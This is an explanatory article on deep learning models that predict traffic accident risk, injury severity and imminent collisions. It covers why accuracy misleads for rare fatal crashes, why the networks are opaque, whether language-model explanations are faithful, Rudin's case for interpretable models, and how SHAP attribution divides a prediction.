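# Opaque deep learning models of traffic accidents and whether explanations by language models make them interpretable

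## What accident models predict and what it means to explain a prediction

Traffic accident models are statistical and machine-learning programs that estimate where crashes will happen, how badly a crash hurt the people in it, or whether a collision is about to occur. Highway patrols and road agencies use them for planning, and developers build them into driver-assistance systems. Many recent models are deep neural networks, which make predictions through so much arithmetic that nobody can read a reason directly from it. Some researchers propose using language models to address this, because they can process descriptions in words and write out reasons. But a written reason may convince a reader without describing how the prediction came about.

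### Three prediction tasks

Accident risk prediction estimates how likely accidents are at a given place and time. Tennessee's highway patrol launched a statewide system of this kind in late 2013. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Troopers Use Big Data to Predict Crash Sites* (2017), the software combines every crash report in the state with weather conditions, special events and traffic citations. It maps the likelihood of a serious or fatal crash in areas of six by seven miles and blocks of four hours. Police commanders and road agencies typically use such predictions to decide where to station people. *MDAS-GNN* (2025) describes older models for this task as regressions for event counts, which treat each location as independent of its neighbours. Researchers have since moved to deep networks. *MambaLSTM* (2026) lists several kinds, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence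 of time steps, and graph networks, which can follow the connections between roads.

Severity prediction uses the record of a crash to assign it to an injury class. Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, worked with 624,392 crash records from three years. Each record covers the crash, the road, the vehicles and the people, and the model chooses among five classes: no apparent injury, possible injury, minor injury, serious injury and fatal. The users are safety analysts in cities and states. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RaX-Crash*, modelled collisions in New York City and list enforcement, infrastructure redesign and health campaigns as the decisions such models could inform. Because officers fill in much of the record after the crash, Saroj and colleagues prefer to call the task retrospective classification unless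 someone first removes the fields that reveal the injury outcome.

Accident anticipation models use video, usually from a dashcam, to predict whether a collision is about to happen. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, describe the usual set-up: a network computes a risk score from the current frame and the frames before it, and the system alerts the driver when the score passes a preset threshold. (Their own network outputs a separate score for each of many moments up to two seconds ahead.) A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but causes more false alarms, and they regard more than one false alarm a minute as unacceptable. In two sets of videos they used, the first sign of danger that human annotators marked came on average 1.86 and 1.66 seconds before the crash, which leaves little time for a warning. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan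 (2026), in *VAGNet*, also mention automated cars, which could respond to a warning by driving defensively or handing control to a person.

The output can be a single word. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) sets a version of the task for video assistants in which the only correct response is "Warning", given at the earliest moment when the risk is reliably recognisable.

### Why accuracy misleads when deaths are rare

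Very few crashes are fatal. The federal summary *Quick Facts 2024* lists 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in the United States that year, of which 36,297, or about 0.59%, were fatal. A program that labelled every crash non-fatal would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every fatal crash. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is therefore a poor measure of how well a model identifies fatal crashes, the class that matters most.

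Researchers get round this by scoring each class separately. For the fatal class, precision is the share of crashes labelled fatal that really were fatal, and recall is the share of truly fatal crashes that the model labels fatal. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) gives formulas for two common ways to average these scores over the classes. Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by that class's share of the records and adds up the results. Macro F1 is the simple average of the class scores, so a class of six crashes counts as much as a class of 700.

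In an invented example, two models classify 1,000 crashes: 700 without injury, 294 with injury and 6 fatal. These proportions roughly match the federal estimates for 2024 that the National Safety Council (NSC) reproduces. Both models correctly classify 630 of the crashes without injury and label the other 70 as injury crashes. Both also label 70 injury crashes as crashes without injury. Model A never predicts "fatal" and labels all six fatal crashes as injury crashes. Model B correctly classifies three of the six fatal crashes and wrongly labels three injury crashes as fatal.

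| | Crashes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no injury | 700 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| F1, injury | 294 | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| F1, fatal | 6 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Weighted F1 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| Macro F1 | 1,000 | 55.1% | 71.7% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two models, and weighted F1 barely does, because the fatal class has a weight of 0.006. But their macro F1 scores differ by more than 16 points.

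Real models also reach high accuracy while predicting fatal crashes poorly. On a random test sample of 3,000 Tennessee crashes, Saroj and colleagues' model reached 81.4% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 81.8%, but a macro F1 of 46.8% and an F1 of 17.4% for fatal crashes. Labelling every crash in that sample "no apparent injury" would have given 78.8% accuracy. The sample held only ten fatal crashes, so one or two different predictions could change the F1 for fatal crashes considerably. In New York, Zhu and colleagues trained a model that reached 78.96% accuracy but identified no fatal crashes. Giving the rare classes more weight in training raised recall for fatal crashes to only 7.7% and lowered accuracy to 78.28%.

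### Deep networks, language models and chains of thought

A deep network makes predictions through simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes numbers that describe the input, multiplies them by adjustable weights, sums the products, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the prediction. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the known answers. Anything the network learns about speed or seat belts is spread across its weights, not written by a programmer as a rule.

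A language model is a deep network that generates text one word or piece of a word (a "token") at a time, by computing which is likely to come next. To use one on crash records, researchers turn the coded fields into sentences and have the model output an injury class. This alone produces no reasons for the prediction. The Tennessee model, an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, outputs one of five special tokens, each standing for an injury class. Its user sees no more of how it reached the answer than the user of any other deep network.

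A language model gives reasons when it writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how such reasoning works, distinguishes it from implicit reasoning, which takes place entirely in the numbers inside the network. Both can happen at once. Each word of a chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can serve as a kind of external memory. Meanwhile, the network's layers may also be working out the answer by a shorter route that the text doesn't show.

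### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction.

Suppose a severity model receives the record of a crash in which a car was travelling far above the limit. The record also contains a code that officers enter only when a specialist team for fatal crashes attends. The model classifies the crash as fatal and writes that the high speed made the impact unsurvivable. Any traffic officer would accept that explanation, but the prediction stays the same when an analyst lowers the recorded speed and changes to "serious injury" when the analyst deletes the code. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful.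 An agency that trusted it might use the model to estimate how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent, although nothing shows that the model can estimate this. The example is invented, but the hazard is familiar enough that Saroj and colleagues call for an audit of crash records for fields that reveal the outcome.

Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but useless to most readers. "Field 37 had the value 4" would be such an explanation of the same prediction, though it would be very useful to the developer who has to remove field 37.

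An explanation can be faithful or persuasive even when the prediction is wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong prediction. They also cite studies in which people found explanations of wrong predictions persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and mistakes the reasons given with it for the ones that produced it.

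Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers must therefore rely on indirect tests, such as changing one part of the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that a yes-or-no verdict was the wrong goal, because every explanation simplifies. The practical aim is to find out how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

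Sometimes the rule a language model states is clearly not what produced its predictions. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), researchers gave language models 20 small tables of numbers and had them predict the missing labels and state the rule they used. In four of the 20 tasks, the predictions largely fitted the data but the stated rule did not.

### Before the answer, after it, or from another model

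A language model can explain its own prediction by writing a chain of thought before it answers or by explaining the answer afterwards. Both are self-explanations. In narration, a language model explains a prediction that a different model made.

The order matters because text can only influence what comes after it. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, puts this in terms of probabilities. If x is the input, t the reasoning and y the answer, a model that reasons first produces them with probability

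p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

The last factor contains t, so the reasoning can affect the answer. If a model answers first and then writes an explanation e, the product is p(y | x) × p(e | x, y), and the answer does not depend on the explanation.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer but does not have to, so it may not be faithful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers before the model had written any reasoning. In such a case, the chain of thought may be a justification after the fact, even though it was written before the answer.

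An explanation written after an answer is not necessarily false. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it, in eight models that take both images and text. The researchers erased one object from a picture, measured how much the answer probabilities changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the object. On one dataset, the correlation between the change and the mention averaged 0.303 for explanations written after the answer and 0.200 for reasoning written before it. On another, the figures were 0.264 and 0.129. These correlations are weak and come from everyday photographs, but they were higher for explanations written after the answer in every model on both datasets. The test measures whether an explanation mentions the evidence that affected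 the answer, which can be true whether or not the explanation itself affected the answer, and vice versa.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are sceptical of self-explanations in either position. They argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about how that process ran.

Narration is further removed from the model's computation, because the program that writes the explanation took no part in the prediction. In the New York system, a model built from decision trees computes the probability of each injury class. A small language model then receives a description of the crash and those probabilities, say 0.08 for a fatal outcome, and writes a short explanation and a policy suggestion. The prompt doesn't show how the trees arrived at 0.08, so the language model can only supply plausible reasons.

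Developers can give a language model that explains predictions more information, such as Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave them to five language models explaining predictions about credit, employment and education. Depending on the model, the narratives gave the direction of an input's influence correctly between 71% and 99% of the time. Most of the errors (86%) presented something that had counted in a person's favour as a reason for the rejection. One small model made this error in 37 of 39 cases for employees with one to five years of work experience, apparently because a short career sounds like a drawback. A language model explaining crash predictions could make the same error. If rain lowered the predicted severity, perhaps because drivers slow down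 in it, a fluent explanation might still list rain as a danger.

These errors are at least easy to catch, since a checker can compare the text with the numbers. But a narration that matches the numbers is only as faithful as they are.

### Who needs the explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues say that explanations should help particular people make decisions, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The people who need explanations of accident models differ a great deal, as do the decisions they make.

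A road engineer deciding whether to rebuild a junction has to find out whether the predicted risk depends on the road, such as its sight lines or signal timing, or on something that rebuilding will not change, such as how diligently the local police file reports. Rebuilding for the wrong reason wastes money and leaves the danger in place.

An investigator studying a single crash wants to know what caused it. Even a faithful explanation of a severity prediction cannot establish the cause, because it describes only the model. Saroj and colleagues likewise note that methods that mark the influential parts of a crash record do not establish what caused the injury. An explanation can still help the investigator decide which entries in the record to check. If the crash involved a driver-assistance system, the investigator may also need to find out why it gave no alert, and a plausible explanation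 is useless for that unless it is also faithful.

*Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (2025) presents an anticipation system that converts the positions of objects in the scene into alerts in words. A driver has perhaps two seconds to react, which is probably only enough time to use a few words naming the hazard and its direction. A paragraph of reasoning, even a faithful one, would come too late to help the driver avoid the collision.

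## Why deep accident models are hard to interpret

A person can't read a deep network line by line, the way they can read the statistical models that safety analysts were using to predict crash severity before deep networks came into use.

### A crash model that a person can read

The usual choices are the ordered probit and the ordered logit. Both assume that every crash has a hidden severity score. *The internal and external cost of motor vehicle crashes* writes the score as

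y* = Xβ + ε

Here X holds the recorded facts about the crash, β has one coefficient for each fact, and ε is an error term for unrecorded factors. Cut-points divide the range of scores into injury classes. The probit assumes normally distributed errors, while the logit uses the similar logistic distribution, which makes the arithmetic easier.

Harden, Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling injury severity among motor vehicle occupants*, fitted an ordered logit to the records of 578,796 people injured in vehicles in Ohio. From twelve yes-or-no factors, the model predicts whether an injury was non-severe, serious or fatal. Anyone with a calculator can work out a prediction. Suppose an injured person wore no seat belt (coefficient 1.50) in a vehicle built before 2010 (0.30) that was travelling at an unsafe speed (0.53). The calculation starts from a cut-point of 3.15 and subtracts the three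 coefficients:

3.15 − 1.50 − 0.30 − 0.53 = 0.82

This value, 0.82, is the logarithm of the odds that the injury is non-severe, and 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.82) converts it into a probability of 69.4%. Repeating the calculation with the other cut-point, 5.38, gives a 95.5% probability that the injury is not fatal. The difference between the two, about 26%, is the probability of a serious injury, and the remaining 4.5% is the probability of death. For an injured person with none of the twelve factors, the probability is 3.7% for a serious injury and 0.5% for death.

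Each coefficient can also be interpreted on its own. Going without a seat belt multiplies the odds of a more severe outcome by e^1.50, or about 4.5, and the coefficient's 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 1.48 to 1.53. The coefficient for swerving to avoid something is 0.06, and its interval includes zero, running from −0.04 to 0.15, so it is unclear whether swerving makes any difference. Odd results are also easy to spot. Distraction and following too closely both have negative coefficients, so they lower the predicted severity, although distraction is unlikely to protect people. Following too closely probably leads to many low-speed rear-end collisions, and Harden and colleagues note that police records understate distraction.

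The equation is easy to read partly because it adds up a separate term for each risk factor. A missing seat belt, for example, multiplies the odds by 4.5 at any speed and in any car. Harden and colleagues conclude that interactions between risk factors drive the worst outcomes, but their published equation has no interaction terms, so it cannot show this. The predicted risk climbs steeply when several factors coincide simply because each one multiplies the odds.

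### What the coefficients leave out

Even a precise coefficient may not measure a causal effect. *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality* (Mannering, Bhat and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who crash are not a random sample of people who drive. Those who don't wear seat belts may also drive more aggressively and so have more violent crashes. If so, the coefficient for seat belts partly measures the effect of aggressive driving. Similarly, when there is snow on a mountain pass, cautious drivers stay at home or take another form of transport, so a model of the crashes that do happen may attribute to the snow effects that are due to the kind of people willing to drive in it.

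Crashes with identical records also differ in ways no officer wrote down. Some statistical models allow for this by letting a coefficient vary from crash to crash. Others model the decision to wear a seat belt jointly with the injury, to separate the effect of the belt from the habits of people who don't wear one. Mannering and colleagues favour such methods but admit that these are complex and hard to apply to very large datasets.

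Mannering and colleagues describe a trade-off between prediction and causal understanding. Neural networks and other data-driven methods handle large datasets and often predict well, but they explain little about causes. An engineer who wants to know what would happen if a road's shoulder were six feet wide instead of four needs a causal answer. Some researchers argue that making no prediction is better than making one from a flawed causal model. Mannering and colleagues disagree because predictions are useful in themselves, but they warn that purely predictive models can fail when vehicles, roads or habits change. For example, if new safety features make cautious drivers confident enough to go out in snow, the mix of drivers on snowy roads changes and the pattern in the earlier data no longer holds.

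Opacity is a separate problem from the difficulty of identifying causes. The Ohio model is completely readable, but it still cannot separate the effect of wearing a seat belt from the effects of differences between drivers. A deep network usually has the same limitation and is also unreadable to its users.

### Inside a severity network

A severity network starts from the same kind of record. Somvanshi, Hebli and colleagues (2025), in *Tabular Data with Class Imbalance*, trained such networks on 23,301 Texas records of crashes involving electric vehicles. They gave each category its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if not, and rescaled quantities such as the speed limit. A crash on a dark, wet road becomes a row of numbers with a 1 under both "dark" and "wet" and perhaps 1.2 under "speed limit", meaning 1.2 standard deviations above the average.

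Every number still has a label at this stage, but the label is only as reliable as its documentation. Xiao and Duan (2025), in *An explainable multi-task deep learning framework for crash severity prediction*, used 9,957 crash records from Shaanxi province in China. Their table of variables defines alcohol code 1 as drunk driving, but their discussion of the results treats it as a low alcohol level. A reader who relied on the wrong definition would mistake the direction of alcohol's effect.

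The names disappear in the first hidden layer. One of the Texas networks has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. In a plain network of that size, each unit in the first layer computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the columns of the record, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Some units could be readable. If a unit had a weight of 1 on "dark", 1 on "wet", 0 on everything else and a constant of −1, it would output 1 for crashes on dark, wet roads and 0 for all others. But training only rewards better predictions, not tidy units. A typical unit might have a weight of 0.31 on "dark", −0.12 on one make of car and 0.07 on Tuesdays, with further weights on every other column. If its output is 0.84, no phrase in ordinary language describes what there is 0.84 of.

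The second layer combines those 128 outputs into 64 numbers, using 8,192 more weights. The last layer turns these into one score for each injury class, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The inputs and the final probabilities are readable. An analyst can also print out every number in between, but can't translate those numbers into statements about traffic.

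### Inside a graph network

A graph network that maps accident risk treats each stretch of road as a node and links it to the roads it meets. Suppose an invented city records eight numbers for every road and hour, including the speed limit, the traffic volume, the rainfall and the past year's crashes. A typical layer updates each road's numbers as follows:

new numbers = f(A × own numbers + B × average of the neighbours' numbers)

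A and B are tables of weights set in training, and f is a simple function like the one in the severity network. After one layer, the numbers for Mill Road, say, contain information about every road that meets it. After two, they also contain information about roads two junctions away. A recurrent part then processes the day hour by hour, updating a set of memory numbers. By six in the evening, these combine the morning's rain, the afternoon's traffic and the crash history of the whole neighbourhood. A final layer turns them into a crash probability for each road in the next hour.

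Inputs such as the rainfall on Mill Road lose their separate meanings at the model's first update, which turns each number into a blend of different quantities from different roads. Later steps blend in different hours. If the finished map shows Mill Road in red at six o'clock, the reason could be its own sharp bend or a queue that usually builds up on the next road, and the map doesn't show which.

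### Inside a video model

A single pixel in a video has little meaning because it records only how bright a colour is at one point. VAGNet, an accident anticipation model built by Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, takes in the current frame and the 15 before it, about 1.6 seconds of driving at ten frames a second. A large video network that other researchers had already trained converts these frames into 768 numbers for the current frame. Nobody chose any of these numbers to represent the distance to the car in front or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

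Another layer compresses these numbers. A transformer then combines the numbers from different frames. This type of network computes how much weight each item in a sequence should have for the others. A graph step links each frame to earlier ones, and the final layers output the probability of an accident. An analyst could look up which frames had the most weight, but that would not show what in those frames mattered.

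In older systems, people could check one step, object detection. These systems first detected objects, typically up to 19 per frame, and drew a box around each, so a developer could see whether the program had missed a cyclist. VAGNet skips this step because it takes a lot of computing time, so it produces no list of objects to check. Its developers expected the large video network to represent objects implicitly, and VAGNet was more precise than the older systems they compared it with.

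The model in *FLaRA* (Caselli, Trinci and colleagues, 2026) is a step further removed from the visible scene. It processes two seconds of video, forecasts the internal numbers that the next two seconds would produce, and bases its prediction only on that forecast. A person can't check whether the forecast looks realistic, because it contains no pictures, and training compares it only with the internal numbers of the real future frames. On a test set of 1,344 clips, the model scored 86.6 for average precision, which measures how well a model separates clips that lead up to a collision or near-collision from ordinary driving. The best earlier model scored 85.2 and had about four times as many trainable weights.

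Opacity can hide serious mistakes in deep accident models. Many models reached an average precision above 99% on one widely used dataset in which most of the accident clips are poor-quality YouTube videos, while the clips of normal driving are sharp. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan think these models were probably recognising the video quality, and they left the dataset out of their own tests. If the models had produced a readable rule such as "blurred picture, therefore accident", the problem would have been easy to notice. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also write in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Explainable Vehicle Collision Prediction* that it is hard to tell whether deep collision models in general rely on the wrong features.

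### Scattered features and interactions

A network that predicts accident severity may have no single unit that represents alcohol. It can represent alcohol through small contributions from dozens of units, each of which also responds to the hour, the type of road and the driver's age. Examining any one of these units reveals little, and removing it may hardly change the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven items in mind at once. If a prediction depends on 192 hidden numbers, displaying them all would give a reader far more than that to keep in mind.

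Interactions cause a different difficulty. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as when a wet road matters more at high speed. In a statistical model, the analyst has to add a term for each interaction. The twelve factors in the Ohio study form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, so analysts test only a few. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government, traditional safety analysis has not fully accounted for interactions among weather, driving behaviour and road conditions.

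A network can learn interactions without anyone listing them. In the invented unit that responds only to dark, wet roads, for example, the cut-off at zero makes the effect of "wet" depend on "dark". The drawback is that a wet road no longer has a single effect. The effect may be large on a fast road at night and close to zero in a car park at noon. Any single figure is either an average over many situations or the effect in only one crash.

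### Night and alcohol

Inputs that nearly always occur together create an ambiguity that would remain even if every unit in the network were readable. In an invented set of 1,000 crashes, almost all the drivers who had been drinking crashed at night, and almost all the sober ones crashed by day. A model that uses only the time of day and predicts a severe injury for every night crash would make almost the same predictions as a model that uses only alcohol and predicts a severe injury whenever the driver had been drinking.

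| | Crashes | Severe injuries | Night model | Alcohol model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, alcohol | 200 | 120 | Severe | Severe |
| Day, sober | 780 | 78 | Not severe | Not severe |
| Night, sober | 10 | 5 | Severe | Not severe |
| Day, alcohol | 10 | 5 | Not severe | Severe |

The alcohol model and the night model give the same answer for 980 of the 1,000 crashes, and each classifies 832 correctly, so accuracy scores cannot distinguish them. But they disagree about the effects of policies the city might consider. If nobody drove after drinking, the alcohol model predicts that all 210 of its severe cases would disappear, while the night model predicts no change. If deliveries moved from night to day, the night model predicts fewer severe cases, while the alcohol model predicts no change.

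Many models lie between these two. One could give night and alcohol equal weight, another could split it 70 to 30, and their predictions would still agree on nearly every crash. A deep network trained on these records may learn any such split, perhaps a different one each time it is trained from new random weights. An ordered logit has the same problem, but the analyst can detect it there, because the confidence intervals for two coefficients become very wide when their inputs nearly always coincide. The output of an ordinary network includes no comparable sign that the data cannot separate the two inputs.

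When factors are correlated, an explanation can also match a model's predictions but be wrong about how the model makes them. "This crash was severe because it happened at night" matches the alcohol model's predictions in 98% of cases, but that model never uses the time of day. Rudin gives a real example involving COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated its scores with a simple model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the imitation could match the scores even if COMPAS used only those two factors. Rudin concludes that such imitations are summaries of a model's predictions and that researchers should stop calling them explanations.

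### Equally accurate models and rare outcomes

It is common for several models to fit a dataset about equally well, as the night and alcohol models do. Statisticians call the collection of such models the dataset's Rashomon set. Xiao and Duan's results suggest how these models can differ on crash data. They ran one crash through five models, all of which correctly predicted one injury, and listed the factors that most influenced each prediction. The top factor was different on each list: the intersection, the type of vehicle, an unknown road condition, the driver's short experience and the driver's sex. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models' overall accuracy ranged from about 60% to 67% and the lists may not describe the models correctly. Still, an investigator who saw only one list would not know that the others existed.

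Models with the same design can also make different predictions. Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment*, used satellite images of Texas to train two model designs, three times each, to recognise places with a history of fatal crashes. The three versions of one design did not all agree on 16.9% of the places, and those of the other did not all agree on 15.1%. Whether a model marked these places as dangerous therefore depended on the training run. An explanation of one version's answer would not show that another version gave the opposite answer.

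Rare outcomes make these problems worse because the data contain few examples of them. Elallaf and colleagues cite an estimate that a 25-square-metre piece of American road has a 0.1% chance of an accident in a year. Suppose a dataset contains six fatal crashes, and five of them involved old cars on country roads at dusk. A network can fit those five using the light, the road, the age of the cars or any combination of these, and the test data will contain too few fatal crashes to show which choice was right.

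A common remedy is to create artificial records of the rare class. Xiao and Duan's method takes two real records, xᵢ and xⱼ, and places a new one between them:

x_new = xᵢ + δ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with δ between 0 and 1

Interpolation works for quantities such as speed but can produce meaningless values for categories. If darkness is coded as 1 and daylight as 0, interpolating from a crash in the dark to one in daylight with a δ of 0.4 gives a lighting value of 0.6, which matches neither category. Unless the software rounds the value, the network learns partly from crashes that could not have happened.

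Artificial records can also inflate the results. Two of Somvanshi and colleagues' networks found 100% of the severe and fatal cases, which would be remarkable for real crashes. But according to their paper, they balanced the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Most people in the original records were uninjured, yet the balanced set had 19,907 severe or fatal cases and only 8,326 without injury. If artificial cases ended up in the test data, many of them would have lain between records the networks had already seen.

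### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, its user cannot tell whether a given case is in the other 10%. An interpretable model avoids this problem because users can follow its computation directly and don't need a separate explanation.

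The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin considers this a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. The algorithm that found the rules minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list takes a lot of computation, and choosing sensible inputs takes expertise, but Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile to avoid a flawed model. It can even improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, while understanding the results helped the team find errors in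 the data and make much larger gains.

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon set, the set of models that fit the data about equally well. If this set is very large, at least one model in it is probably simple enough to read, even though having so many models also makes any one explanation doubtful. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

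The best reply is that simpler models miss interactions between factors. Xiao and Duan write that logistic regression, a close relative of the ordered logit, cannot capture how road geometry and driver behaviour combine. This is true of the basic version, but an analyst can add interaction terms, and a list of rules contains them automatically, as in "no seat belt and unsafe speed". Rudin argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. She would use an opaque model to learn how much accuracy is possible, then look for a readable model that matches it. Her argument is convincing for a few strong interactions, but if the accuracy comes from hundreds of weak ones, a model that included them all would be as hard to read as a neural network.

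Experiments can show which of these is true of crashes, but recent papers on deep severity models often don't run the right ones. Xiao and Duan compared their network with two other networks, a large set of decision trees and a method that combines clustering with another kind of classifier, but not with the logistic regression they criticise. Somvanshi and colleagues compared three deep models with one another. Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*, searched automatically for a good model of 2.3 million Ohio vehicle records and used an attribution method to explain it. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) sets a better example by comparing a readable model with standard regressions, boosted trees and neural models on the same claims.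 An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each input and can include terms for a limited number of pairs of inputs, so it can represent some interactions in a form people can plot and inspect.

Rudin's argument is strongest for severity prediction, where the columns of a crash record already have meanings. An agency has little reason to accept an opaque deep network until someone shows that it predicts clearly better than a well-built readable model on the same crashes. A readable model would show whether it uses night or alcohol to predict severity, but not whether either one affects severity.

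Dashcam video is much harder, because no short list of rules about pixels could recognise a cyclist. Rudin suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. One such network identifies a bird by how closely its head and feathers resemble those of birds in the training pictures, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it is based on. An anticipation model could in principle compare the road ahead with stored near-misses, but it would have to match movements as well as shapes within the second or two before a crash.

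## What attribution studies reveal about accident models

Agencies can explain an opaque model's predictions without a language model by using attribution, which gives each input a number measuring how much it contributed to a prediction. Many crash studies compute these numbers with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP uses the formula to divide the difference between one prediction and a baseline prediction among the inputs, such as alcohol or the speed limit.

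### How the Shapley formula divides a prediction

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a crash is fatal as 0.05 if it involved neither alcohol nor a work zone, 0.25 with alcohol only, 0.08 with a work zone only and 0.60 with both. For a crash with both, the attribution has to divide an increase of 0.55 between the two factors. Alcohol raises the probability by 0.20 if an analyst adds it first, but by 0.52 if the analyst adds it after the work zone. Alcohol's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.36.

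| | Alcohol adds | Work zone adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol first | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Work zone first | 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52 | 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Reyya and Cheng (2024), in *ROADFIRST*, give the formula for any number of inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs without input i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the sum runs over every such group. With two inputs, each group has a weight of ½, which gives the averages in the table. The values always add up to the whole difference from the baseline, here 0.36 + 0.19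 = 0.55.

The two averages don't show the interaction between alcohol and the work zone. Alcohol alone adds 0.20 and the work zone alone adds 0.03, so the other 0.32 of the rise occurs only when both are present. The formula splits this equally between the two factors. A second model might output 0.41 with alcohol only and 0.24 with a work zone only, and match the first model when both factors or neither are present. This model has no interaction, but its Shapley values for this crash are also 0.36 and 0.19. Removing the work zone would lower the first model's probability by 0.35 and the second's by 0.19. An agency deciding whether to suspend roadworks on Saturday nights would want to know which of the two models it had.

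A separate calculation can recover the interaction by reporting 0.20, 0.03 and 0.32 separately. *Enhancing Crash Frequency Modeling Based on Augmented Multi-Type Data* (2025) plots interactions between lane width and curvature and between traffic volume and lighting. In *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* (2026), the strongest interaction in the crash model is between the proportion of cars and the proportion of sidewalk. But a calculation for pairs still splits up any effect that requires three factors together.

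The exact calculation soon becomes impractical because every extra input doubles the number of groups. A shortcut gives exact values for models made of decision trees, but for other models SHAP usually samples some of the groups. SHAP also has to simulate leaving an input out, since a network trained with a column for alcohol cannot run without a value there. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, predicted whether medical shipments would travel by air or by surface. For each shipment they explained, they sampled 400 groups and filled in the missing inputs from 25 representative records, which took 10,000 runs of the model.

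The inputs can be pieces of text as well as columns in a table. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) applies the formula to whole sentences of a crash description, while *CrashSage* (2025) uses gradients to score individual words.

### What SHAP studies of crashes found

Castellani and colleagues divided vehicles in Ohio accidents into those in which somebody was seriously or fatally injured and all others, which were about 100 times as numerous. After trying thousands of models, they chose a ridge logistic regression with 17 inputs, which is simple enough to read even without SHAP. Given one severe and one non-severe case from about two million held-out records, it ranks the severe one higher 84.9% of the time. Location (city, village or township) ranked highest by SHAP, followed by the posted speed limit and the contributing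 circumstance, such as following too closely. Alcohol, drugs and distraction ranked lower, which the researchers suggest may be because they are rare.

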